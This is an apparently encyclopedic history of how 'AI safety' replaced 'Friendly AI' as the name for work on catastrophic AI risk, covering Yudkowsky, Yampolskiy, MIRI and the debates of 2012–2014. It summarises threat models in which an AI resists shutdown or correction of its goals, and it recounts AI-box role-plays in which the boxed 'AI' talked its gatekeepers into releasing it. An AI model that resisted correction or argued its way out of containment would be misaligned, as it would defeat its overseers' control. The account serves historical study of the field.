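# How "AI safety" became the general name for concern about catastrophic AI, 2012–2016

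## What the concern was called before 2012

AI safety is the general name for work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers both ordinary malfunctions, such as a robot arm crushing a bystander, and the possibility that a future system far more capable than people causes a catastrophe for all of humanity. Scientists and novelists worried about such a catastrophe long before anyone called the subject AI safety. In the 2000s, the few people who worked on it mostly called it "Friendly AI", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, defined in 2001. "AI safety" largely replaced that term between 2012 and 2016.

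### The worry in outline

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, give the usual starting point as a 1965 remark by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, add that powerful enough hardware might exist before the software does. If computers keep getting faster while nobody can write a generally intelligent program, whoever finally writes one will have an abundance of computing power to run it on. People might get little warning in either case.

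Another concern was what such a machine would try to do. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give an example in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. If a system is told to minimise human suffering, added up over time, its best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible, because humans suffer even in paradise. The harm comes from a goal that sounds fine but leaves something out, and requires no malice in the machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, reprinted the passage in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013).

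A system might resist if its makers noticed a mistake and tried to switch it off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, since otherwise it will not achieve the goal. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) illustrates the last point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people killed. A machine with a bad goal has the same reason to resist having that goal corrected.

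The two also explain why ordinary engineering checks would not catch the problem beforehand. The designers of a nuclear reactor list the things that can go wrong, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and design it so that none of them does great harm. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not list its moves. If they had chosen the moves themselves, it would have played no better than they did. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can pursue goals across the full range of human tasks, would act in settings that nobody had listed. So its engineers would have to verify what it was trying to do, which is much harder than testing what it does.

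Bostrom counts the outcome among the "existential risks", which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a very capable system would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't behave that way, and that it is unclear whether a general AI would.

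### Who held this view, and what academics made of it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity Institute were the two organisations behind the argument around 2011. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it at first intended to build such an AI. It later turned to the dangers, though Burden and colleagues could not determine when, and it became MIRI in 2013 (they say 2012). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including advanced AI.

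The community was small and had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The investor Peter Thiel and the programmer Jaan Tallinn supplied much of the early money. New people joined largely through LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Singularity Institute reported that many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there.

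Academic AI researchers had mostly ignored all this. When Yudkowsky released a first version of his treatise on Friendly AI in April 2001, McCullagh (2001) asked for reactions for a *Wired* article, *Making HAL Your Pal*. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the difficulty lay. He said that building a reasonably intelligent system at all was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Yudkowsky had no working system with which to answer him. In an exchange published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001), he complained to the reporter that the institute openly said it had no code and was begging for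 the money to write some.

He met no less criticism from people who shared his interests. On a mailing list that carried the *Wired* article, Eugene Leitl sided with the anonymous critic, and Adrian Tymes (2001) wrote "Ditto" in a reply headed *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*.

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Its section on the ethics and risks of AI gave a paragraph or two each to unemployment and loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the possible end of the human race. MIRI was understandably pleased, since by its count 1,200 universities used the book. But a few textbook pages did not amount to a research community. Around 2011, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman's *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, still opened by asking whether machine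 morality merited scholarly time or was material for science fiction.

### What "friendly" meant, and what people heard

Yudkowsky announced the first version of *Creating Friendly AI* on a mailing list on 18 April 2001, under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The finished edition of June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), defines "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI capable enough to make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals". Its glossary also uses the term for a system that someone designed to be Friendly, or one that currently is.

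The definition concerns an AI's actions. Yudkowsky wrote that he meant a set of outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly, and that he did not mean to imply any particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In one of his illustrations, a perfectly Friendly AI controlling traffic sends cars to whichever side of the road produces fewer accidents. It counts as Friendly whether or not it feels anything about motorists. The definition also requires the system to benefit people, not just avoid harming them.

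Yudkowsky also rejected solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force.

Few listeners understood the intended meaning of "Friendly AI" from an everyday adjective with a capital letter. The Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology, carried the announcement in its news pages under a joke department called "smart-allies-not-enemies". On Wikipedia's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence*, one reader said he couldn't tell what the article was about: "Is this about a robot, like in the movie AI?" Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and was by then looking for a replacement name, conceded in *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”* (2014) that the term might suggest his institute was trying to build C-3PO, the fussy and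 obliging robot from *Star Wars*.

Even scholars who had read the treatise misunderstood the term. In *Robot Ethics*, an abstract for a computer-ethics conference, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather took Friendly AI to mean giving machines goals such as sympathy towards humanity. They objected that a machine able to rewrite itself would drop those goals first, and proposed instead a social robot with a nature like ours that people treat as an equal. Yudkowsky had spent much of his treatise arguing against expecting human nature in machines. Russell and Norvig, too, described friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which defines it by what the machine wants, whereas the 2001 definition was based on results.

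Yudkowsky is partly to blame for this. Once he had ruled out force, weakness and deception, almost the only way left to make an AI behave well was to shape what it wanted. He told McCullagh that the article should have included the words "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". Bostrom, his closest academic ally, wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) of giving a superintelligence "human-friendly motivations". So the textbook's gloss describes the plan fairly accurately, though it is wrong as a definition. Yudkowsky also called the *Wired* headline about making HAL your pal a good title.

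The word "friendly" continued to cause confusion. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, in a version from late 2014 or after, warned readers that it was a technical term for agents that are safe and useful. According to *Problems with “Friendly AI”* (2021), the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson deliberately use "friendly AI" in the everyday sense, for systems that mimic aspects of human friendship.

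### The other names in use

Machine ethics was the respectable neighbour. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine* in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. The main American association for AI research held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and in 2008 Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, on how to build artificial moral agents. The field's question was how to give a machine the capacity to make moral decisions. One can ask that about a hospital robot with no prospect of an intelligence explosion, and someone who fears an intelligence explosion may care little whether the machine reasons morally so long as people survive it. (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, soon attacked machine ethics on related grounds.)

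Outsiders still tended to confuse Friendly AI with machine ethics. A summary in The New Atlantis describes one essay as challenging Wallach, Allen and Yudkowsky alike. A contributor to Foresight Institute's *Do we need friendly AI* thought that proponents of Friendly AI were trying to redo moral philosophy from scratch, and that it was silly to expect a useful solution. Yudkowsky saw a design problem, but the words "friendly" and "ethics" both made it easy to treat the problem as a debate about values.

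The institute had "Singularity" in its own name. McCullagh reported that even enthusiasts admitted the word had no precise meaning, though most used it for a point at which progress becomes so fast that prediction is futile. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised it, warned that humanity might go extinct, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the Singularity and expected it in 2045. Because the word covered both men's expectations, it was a poor name for a danger. It also put scientists off. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", even though he was writing in *Our Final Century*, his own book about threats to humanity. Yudkowsky's early writing would not have reassured Rees. McCullagh quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity".

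"AI risk" was a more sober term. Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* was titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which placed AI among other possible disasters. But "AI risk" referred only to the danger, so the work of preventing it still had no name.

"AI boxing" was an even narrower term, for keeping a powerful system isolated from the world. Yudkowsky tried to show that this isolation would fail. In March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, he played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. All three gatekeepers did. Role-playing games with three volunteers are weak evidence about superintelligence, but the idea persisted, and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* includes boxing among the questions under its "Friendly AI" heading.

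### What an umbrella label does, and how to tell when one changes

An umbrella label is a name that covers a whole field, including people who disagree about its central problem. A student can use it to find a supervisor, a journal editor can put it on a special issue, and a civil servant can use it in a report without a page of explanation. A foundation can announce a programme under it without first deciding whose theory is right, and reviewers will have some idea which proposals belong. Around 2011 the people worried about catastrophic AI had few of these advantages. Their recruits came through one forum with its own vocabulary, and much of their money came from a couple of rich individuals.

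Yudkowsky did intend "Friendly AI" as a broad term. His glossary calls it an "umbrella term for multiple design methodologies", but all of those methodologies had to satisfy his conditions. People who hoped to keep AI weak or confined worried about the same catastrophe, but their approaches fell outside his definition or conflicted with it. The treatise also discusses policy, and in its table of contents Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment". A name for the whole field would also have to cover people who disagreed with him about those policies.

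Documents can show how a label changed, but some kinds of evidence in them are better than others. Titles are easy to count, but they depend on where a work appears. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" for a Cambridge handbook, and the title suits a handbook chapter. A document's stated scope matters more, because "safety" can refer to faulty robot arms in one document and extinction in another. An organisation's mission statement or job advertisements show what it has chosen to call itself. Perhaps the best evidence is the name used for the field by outsiders with no stake in the choice, such as Russell and Norvig, who used "Friendly AI" in a textbook for undergraduates.

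Later histories are poor evidence of what the concern was called before 2012 because they use the terms of the 2020s. Timelines Wiki starts its timeline of AI safety with a seventeenth-century legend about a golem, and Burden and colleagues describe the work of the 2000s as "AI existential safety". The word "safety" alone is weak evidence too, since Yudkowsky was already writing about "Singularity-Safing" in 2001. Stronger evidence would be "AI safety" used as the name of a subject. In 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote of "safety issues" and of verifying "the safety of the system", but they called the discipline "AI ethics".

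## Papers that proposed "AI safety engineering", 2011–2013

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote of safety as a property of a system. In October 2011, at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, Roman Yampolskiy used the word to name a field, "AI safety engineering". He taught computer science at the University of Louisville, and much of his work was on behavioural biometrics (identifying people by how they behave) and digital forensics. The printed version of his paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (Yampolskiy 2013), argued that people should neither let machines make ethical decisions nor give them rights.

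### The argument of the 2011 paper

Yampolskiy began by listing ten names for the study of machine morality, including "roboethics", "cyborg ethics" and "ethicALife", and complained that nearly all the work under them was philosophy. The debate was mostly about which moral code to install, such as a Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish one. He thought nobody could settle it, because people's ethical norms differ and no single code would satisfy everyone.

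Yampolskiy also argued that human morals would not be good enough in a machine. A machine passes a Moral Turing Test if people cannot tell its moral performance from a person's. People do immoral things, so a machine that passes will do some too. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody needs "Full Ethical Agents", the philosopher James Moor's term for machines that work out right and wrong for themselves. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding". He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the locals obey laws that protect their property.

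The argument from moral disagreement is weaker than it looks, because people also disagree about laws, how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it. A designer who aims for "safe" rather than "moral" still has to choose somebody's standard. But the designer's task is easier, because a machine can meet a specification without judging whether it is just.

Yampolskiy gave a better reason when Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI in 2013. He argued that even if everyone agreed about ethics, a society that hands moral decisions to machines could not take the power back or punish them for deciding badly. It would end up with "an immortal dictator with perfect immunity against any prosecution". Safety engineering, he said, treats an AI as a product, so the only concern is product liability, meaning whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. In his example, a fully autonomous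 military drone has to decide which humans are enemies worth killing, whereas a drone with a person in the loop can find possible targets but must wait for the person to fire.

His proposal was milder than his subtitle. He asked only that scientific work on safe machines "supplement" the philosophy, and he wanted the experts who would supervise a confined AI to know the latest developments in machine ethics.

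Yampolskiy worked out only one technique in any detail, confinement, which the mailing lists called "AI boxing". He restated it as a problem in computer security. The AI must not exchange information with the outside world, by legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the box has authorised it. An AI that gets round this has "escaped". People could still get some use out of a confined AI by asking it "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, thinks them equally likely to work, and needs three years to test each one. She asks the AI which to test first. It can reply with a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. If the answer is wrong, she loses three years that she might have lost anyway.

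In his other paper in the same volume, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) reported that researchers already generally agreed that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined permanently. He also counted five of Yudkowsky's role-playing games, of which three ended in escape and two with the gatekeeper holding out.

Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" to other scientists went well beyond confining AI, to machines that design their own successors, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He wanted safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations with no human involved. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He admitted that some people thought this impossible, because errors multiply as a system grows more complex, a single bug would void every guarantee, and a short circuit could introduce a bug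 after the design was finished.

In the rest of the paper he argued for restricting research. Work on programs that sort mail or check spelling was ethical, he wrote, but work on AGI was not, because an AGI could make people unnecessary and might be able to suffer. He proposed review boards like those in medicine, with the power to deny funding or impose bans. He quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, at some length on how people drift into depending on machines, and he closed with Samuel Butler's 1863 demand that "Every machine of every sort should be destroyed".

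### The longer version with Joshua Fox

Yampolskiy expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, which published it online in 2012 and in print in 2013. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* kept the proposed field, its name and the grand challenge, but reversed much of the reasoning.

The passage from Hanson shows the change best. In 2011 Yampolskiy said Hanson had put the point "elegantly". In the new version the two authors quoted the same passage and accepted it for machines of roughly human ability, but called its extension to superhuman machines "incorrect". People obey laws because they fear punishment and benefit from cooperation. A machine far more powerful than the state could evade the police and would need nothing people could offer, so it would have neither reason to obey.

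They rejected constraints in general for a similar reason, that a machine cleverer than its designers can find a way round any rule they write. They called boxing "a stopgap measure". The machine "must want to cooperate", they wrote, so its makers have to give it the right goals from the start. One good value would not be enough, because a machine that cares only about happiness might wire people's pleasure centres to an electrical supply. They now saw the challenge to science as building systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain" as they improve themselves.

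Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that such a proof was far off. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that vets a successor with the same rules of reasoning seems to need that assurance, because it has to trust proofs that the successor has not yet produced. Yampolskiy and Fox thought the theorem might make it impossible for an AI to prove its successor safe. They took some comfort from Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its own goals, since a first machine with good goals would then share its makers' aim of preserving them.

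By this point, the paper with the engineering title was largely about Friendly AI. It added "Friendly AI" as the eleventh name on the old list of names for machine morality, and later called "Friendliness" the "technical term of art" for its goal. It also softened the attack on machine ethics. It argued that philosophers should expand their discussions to cover superhuman machines, and it changed the heading "AGI Research Is Unethical" to "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical".

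Yampolskiy doesn't seem to have been persuaded. In the 2013 interview, Muehlhauser argued that constraints would fail for fully autonomous machines, which would need to want what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only on AIs that are not fully autonomous. But he also said that "fully autonomous machines can never be safe" and that every step towards a friendly one was impossible. He argued that nobody can program in human values because they are inconsistent and keep changing, and that a superintelligence might discard its fondness for people as a bias, much as some religious people reason their way out of a childhood faith. Muehlhauser replied that he had left Christianity that way, but that humans are not built like rational agents, and that a machine which valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to think the value irrational. When he asked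 whether any winning options were left, Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent, completely safe one.

Within two years, "AI safety engineering" had been used to mean both confining machines and giving them good values, and one of the term's two authors thought the second plan hopeless. This made it a vague name for a method but a promising umbrella label, because people who disagreed about the central problem could use it, which had never been true of "Friendly AI".

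### How much safety engineering the papers contain

Long before 2011, safety engineers had their own standard methods, including the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if each quantity went wrong in each of several set ways, such as no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. For each deviation, the team records the likely causes, the consequences and any safeguards, and recommends a change where there are none. For a hospital robot that delivers medicine, the team would ask what happens if a dose arrives late, arrives twice or goes to the wrong bed.

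Neither paper lists hazards in this way, estimates failure rates, or sets a level of risk at which a designer may stop. The longer paper cites Asimov, Hobbes and Kaczynski, but no textbook or standard of safety engineering. The Wikipedia article *AI safety*, in a copy from March 2026, credits the 2011 paper with listing earlier failures of AI systems. The printed paper has no such list, though a safety engineer might well have started with one. Yampolskiy wrote about past failures later, in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018).

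The papers do overlap with safety engineering on formal proof. Where software must not fail, engineers sometimes write its requirements in mathematical form and have a computer check a model of the program against them. In his grand challenge, Yampolskiy asked for something similar from a machine that rewrites itself. He had some precedent in three works by Diana Gordon (later Gordon-Spears), published between 1998 and 2004, including "Assuring the behavior of adaptive agents", which he cited when he announced the new field. He took confinement from computer security and review boards from medicine, and he developed "artimetrics", his method for identifying software agents and avatars, from his own work in biometrics. The papers therefore took mostly vocabulary from safety engineering, plus one method, formal proof, that their authors conceded they could not yet apply.

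In the interview *John Fox on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2014), a British specialist in medical AI who had applied the older methods to AI explained why it was hard to borrow more of them. In the early 1990s John Fox (not to be confused with Joshua Fox) had set up a project called RED, for Rigorously Engineered Decisions, to design software agents that people could trust with medical decisions. He expected AI companies to accept a duty of care like that of drug manufacturers, but later called this naïve, because the companies cared about getting and keeping customers. He thought HAZOP was probably enough for domestic robots and "nursebots", which can do only a few things. Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he thought the designers of an AGI could not list the situations it would meet, and he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee its safety. He said that, at least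 in computational terms, "We are not even clear yet what it means to be 'safe'".

Machines well short of AGI raise a milder form of the problem. *Safe AI* (2022) describes traditional safety engineering as a discipline for systems that stay the same and work in well-defined settings, neither of which is true of learning systems. The papers of 2011 and 2012 could therefore hardly have applied HAZOP to a superintelligence, but they used the name of an established discipline for a problem it could not handle.

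They also departed from safety engineering on how safe a system must be. Safety engineers try to bring risk down to a tolerable level. Yampolskiy told Muehlhauser that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system", and he meant this as bad news. People who certify aircraft would consider that normal, provided the probability was good enough. In his 2018 paper he made the same demand by arguing that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety must ensure that none succeeds, which he called unachievable. There is a case for the stricter standard if one failure could end humanity, since nobody could learn from the accident. But then the comparison with aircraft and reactors, which makes the name reassuring, no longer holds.

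### Who coined "AI safety"

Yampolskiy's university also credits him with the shorter term. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) states that he "coined the term 'AI safety' in a 2011 publication". The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to humanity, repeats the claim in a prize announcement, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025), which names the Thessaloniki paper. University profiles and prize announcements tend to praise their subjects, so neither source is strong evidence. The Wikipedia article makes a narrower claim, crediting him only with "AI safety engineering".

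The paper's text supports Wikipedia. Yampolskiy announced "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". Two sentences later, he wrote that "a common theme in AI safety research" was the idea of sealing a superintelligence in its hardware. He did not define "AI safety" or set the term off in quotation marks, and he wrote as if such research already existed. Later in the paper, he reported that "the topic of AI safety" was slowly reaching mainstream publications.

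His companion paper shows where this existing research came from. In it he wrote nearly the same sentence about sealed hardware, but called the idea a common theme "in singularity discussion forums". He also called the subject "the field of singularity research" and praised ethics for superintelligent machines as one of its most fruitful areas. He therefore gave the same body of ideas two names in two papers for one conference, singularity research and AI safety research, and used the plainer one in the paper addressed to engineers. Even there he did not commit himself to that name, and listed "AI Confinement", "Machine Ethics" and "Robot Rights" as his keywords.

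Writers had used the words "AI" and "safety" together for years. *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering* (Zerkani and Baker, 1994) has almost the same wording as Yampolskiy's title, but it was about using AI to help safety engineers. John Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* in 2000. Fox recommended the book to a colleague in a mailing list message, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001), six days after Yudkowsky announced his treatise on Friendly AI on another list. Fox and Yudkowsky were apparently working on the safety of AI at the same time without any contact.

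The Friendly AI circle used similar phrases. In November 2000, Yudkowsky replied in a thread titled "AI safeguards" that he was writing a section called "Friendly AI" about these issues. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who argued with the Singularity Institute about regulation, recalled in *SIAI critique* that the institute had asked him to draft an enforceable regulation for "safe AI".

Yampolskiy's paper is the earliest of these examples to use the bare phrase "AI safety" as the name of a subject, but that is far from proof that he coined it. Anyone who writes about the safety of AI may shorten it to "AI safety" without noticing, and his casual use suggests that he did the same or was repeating what he had heard. He has a much stronger claim to have proposed "AI safety engineering" as the name of a field, since he did so explicitly and nobody seems to have a rival claim. Neither claim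 has much to do with when the name "AI safety" caught on. *Alignment and safety part one: what is AI safety*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, dates the community's adoption of the term to around 2015.

### How far the papers spread the name

Yampolskiy did not use the name consistently. In 2011 he called for journals and conferences "devoted to the AI safety research". In the corresponding passage of the *Topoi* version, he and Joshua Fox, both critics of machine ethics, called for ones "devoted to the ethics of future artificial general intelligence", although these were to focus on safety mechanisms. They may have chosen this wording because *Topoi* is a philosophy journal.

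In a 2013 interview, Yampolskiy said he wanted "the issue of AI safety" to become as well known as global warming, and that this would take a popular book because most people don't read research papers. He was raising money online for such a book, *Artificial Superintelligence: a Futuristic Approach*, and a supporter could become one of its editors for $64.

Yampolskiy's largest publication of the period also uses a different name, "AGI risk", in its title. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), published online by the journal *Physica Scripta* in December 2014, is a 33-page survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, with over 300 references. It was meant to introduce newcomers to the field, so Sotala and Yampolskiy had good reason to use the field's name if it had one. They wrote of "AGI risk" throughout the introduction, and their keywords include "AI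 risk", "friendly AI" and "machine ethics" but not "AI safety". Kaj Sotala, who worked at MIRI, was the first author and may have chosen the title.

The term "catastrophic AGI risk" is more precise. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted a risk as catastrophic if it might kill ten million people or more, which excludes hazards such as faulty robot arms. They sorted the responses into action by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that make it safe from within, and they needed the word "safe" only for the last group. They thought regulation and confinement were promising in the medium term, and value learning, in which a machine works out what people want, in the long term. Safety was thus one part of the subject, much as it was in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter.

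MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was using a similar phrase. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes the institute in its introduction as "studying AGI safety". The exchange began in January 2012, three months after the Thessaloniki conference. Muehlhauser knew Yampolskiy's work and later quoted it to him, but he could easily have arrived at the phrase without it.

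The First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering took place in September 2018, seven years after Yampolskiy had asked for such meetings. Bragg and Habli (2018) presented *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* there. By then the shorter name, "AI safety", was in general use.

Later researchers treated Yampolskiy's papers as early works of the field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, list eight publications as general surveys of AI safety, and Yampolskiy co-wrote three of them: the paper with Joshua Fox, the survey with Sotala, and a 2019 classification of AI failures. But the list dates from after the name was established, and it includes a survey that had used a different name for its subject. The list shows that people still read the papers, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone took the name from them.

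Publication counts help even less. Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in research from 2015, but they searched for eleven topics, such as explainability, fairness and privacy, and much of the growth came from work on explaining what AI systems do. Many of those researchers may never have called their work AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that publications grew from 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause.

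## The debate over replacing "Friendly AI", 2012–2014

When Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011, the Singularity Institute still called its research "Friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director that year. According to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he made it more professional, and its relations with AI researchers improved while he ran it. At first he used "AI safety" alongside "Friendly AI", apparently without much thought, but by 2014 he was publicly arguing for replacing the older term.

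### "AI safety" in the 2012 strategy series

In March 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of LessWrong posts called *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He asked what people should do if they accepted that AI might either drive humanity extinct or help build a utopia. In the opening post he explained why they should discuss "AI safety strategy" and asked how "AI safety researchers" should deal with governments and corporations.

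He said a strategy might include raising awareness of the danger, forming a Friendly AI team, looking for ways to confine an AGI, or practising "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Friendly AI was therefore one of several projects that AI safety covered. This reversed the usage of Yudkowsky's treatise, in which "Friendly AI" had been the broad term.

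Muehlhauser probably did not mean to rename anything. He put "AI Risk" in the title of the series, and in his list of open questions he also used "Singularity navigation" and "FAI" (Friendly AI) research. One reader asked whether to call the subject "AI safety strategies" or "Singularity strategies", and preferred the second.

Some of the people in the discussion needed a broader name than "Friendly AI". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone would finish a Friendly AI in time, and he wanted somebody to work on other plans, such as an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. He recalled that his colleagues' estimates, multiplied together, gave a 10–20 per cent chance of disaster, and said he was more worried than they were. In his experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty was getting AGI researchers to admit that there might be safety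 issues at all. Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, thought researchers might then conclude that they could deal with the "safety issues" by following some guidelines for oracles, which he suspected would be worse than not noticing the issues.

People who used "Friendly AI", the institute's best-known term, did not agree on what it covered. In May 2012, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (ChrisHallquist 2012) asked them to "taboo" the term, which on LessWrong means explaining what you mean without using it. Hallquist had read a paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon that seemed to exclude from the term both oracles and "Nanny AI", the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of a machine that would watch over humanity. The official definition required only a stable and desirable utility function (a mathematical ranking of outcomes), so Hallquist could not see why an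 oracle or a nanny should fail it. Muehlhauser replied that, according to a forthcoming article he had written with Bostrom, a Nanny AI might really be a full Friendly AI, even if it didn't sound like one when Goertzel described it in English.

Kaj Sotala answered Hallquist with a collection of definitions. Yudkowsky mostly used "Friendly AI" for any AI that turns out well for people. But Goertzel had described Friendly AI in 2002 as Yudkowsky's particular approach to giving machines morality, and had offered his own instead. In 2011 Mark Waser, another critic, proposed "Rational Universal Benevolence" as a safer alternative to "Friendly AI", which would make no sense if "Friendly AI" meant any AI that turns out well. These critics treated a term meant to cover all such designs as the name of Yudkowsky's, which gave anyone with a different design a reason to avoid it.

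PhilGoetz made the harshest comment. He thought the term "Friendly AI" existed to make people agree that Friendly AI was good before they knew what it was. The same objection could apply to "safety", since hardly anybody opposes it.

### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

Later in 2012 the institute asked LessWrong readers to help it find a new name, in a post titled *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. It worried that the word "singularity" was keeping away many of the people it most wanted to reach. The post offered four possibilities "without trying too hard", and the first was "The Center for AI Safety". The others were the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research.

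One reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another noticed that most of the suggested names tried to include safety or friendliness, and thought this might be a mistake. A hostile commenter said that an organisation called the Centre for AI Safety ought to be working on self-driving cars, but that everything the institute did assumed an intelligence explosion. He had noticed early that the name would naturally cover ordinary malfunctions as well as catastrophe.

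The institute changed its name within a year of the post, which had predicted that it would almost certainly keep the name for at least that long. In December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian educational organisation co-founded by Ray Kurzweil, bought the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January that the institute had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. A LessWrong reader confirmed the confusion, reporting that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in the pub, people who had heard the word "singularity" said "ah, Kurzweil!"

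The sale explains why the institute dropped "Singularity" when it did, but not why it chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name that doesn't mention danger, friendliness or safety. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) called the name's vagueness "a feature, not a bug" and cited market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general.

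By then the institute badly wanted researchers. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that major donors would match gifts up to $115,000, which could bring in $230,000 for its research programme. The Center for Applied Rationality, a new organisation that took over the institute's rationality training, was to raise money separately. The institute had given up its conference and part of its teaching, which left the research it still called Friendly AI. The reasons for the new name applied equally to that term, which sounded partisan to people like Goertzel and Waser.

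### Autopilots and Mars rovers

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called a meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky represented MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of the meeting.

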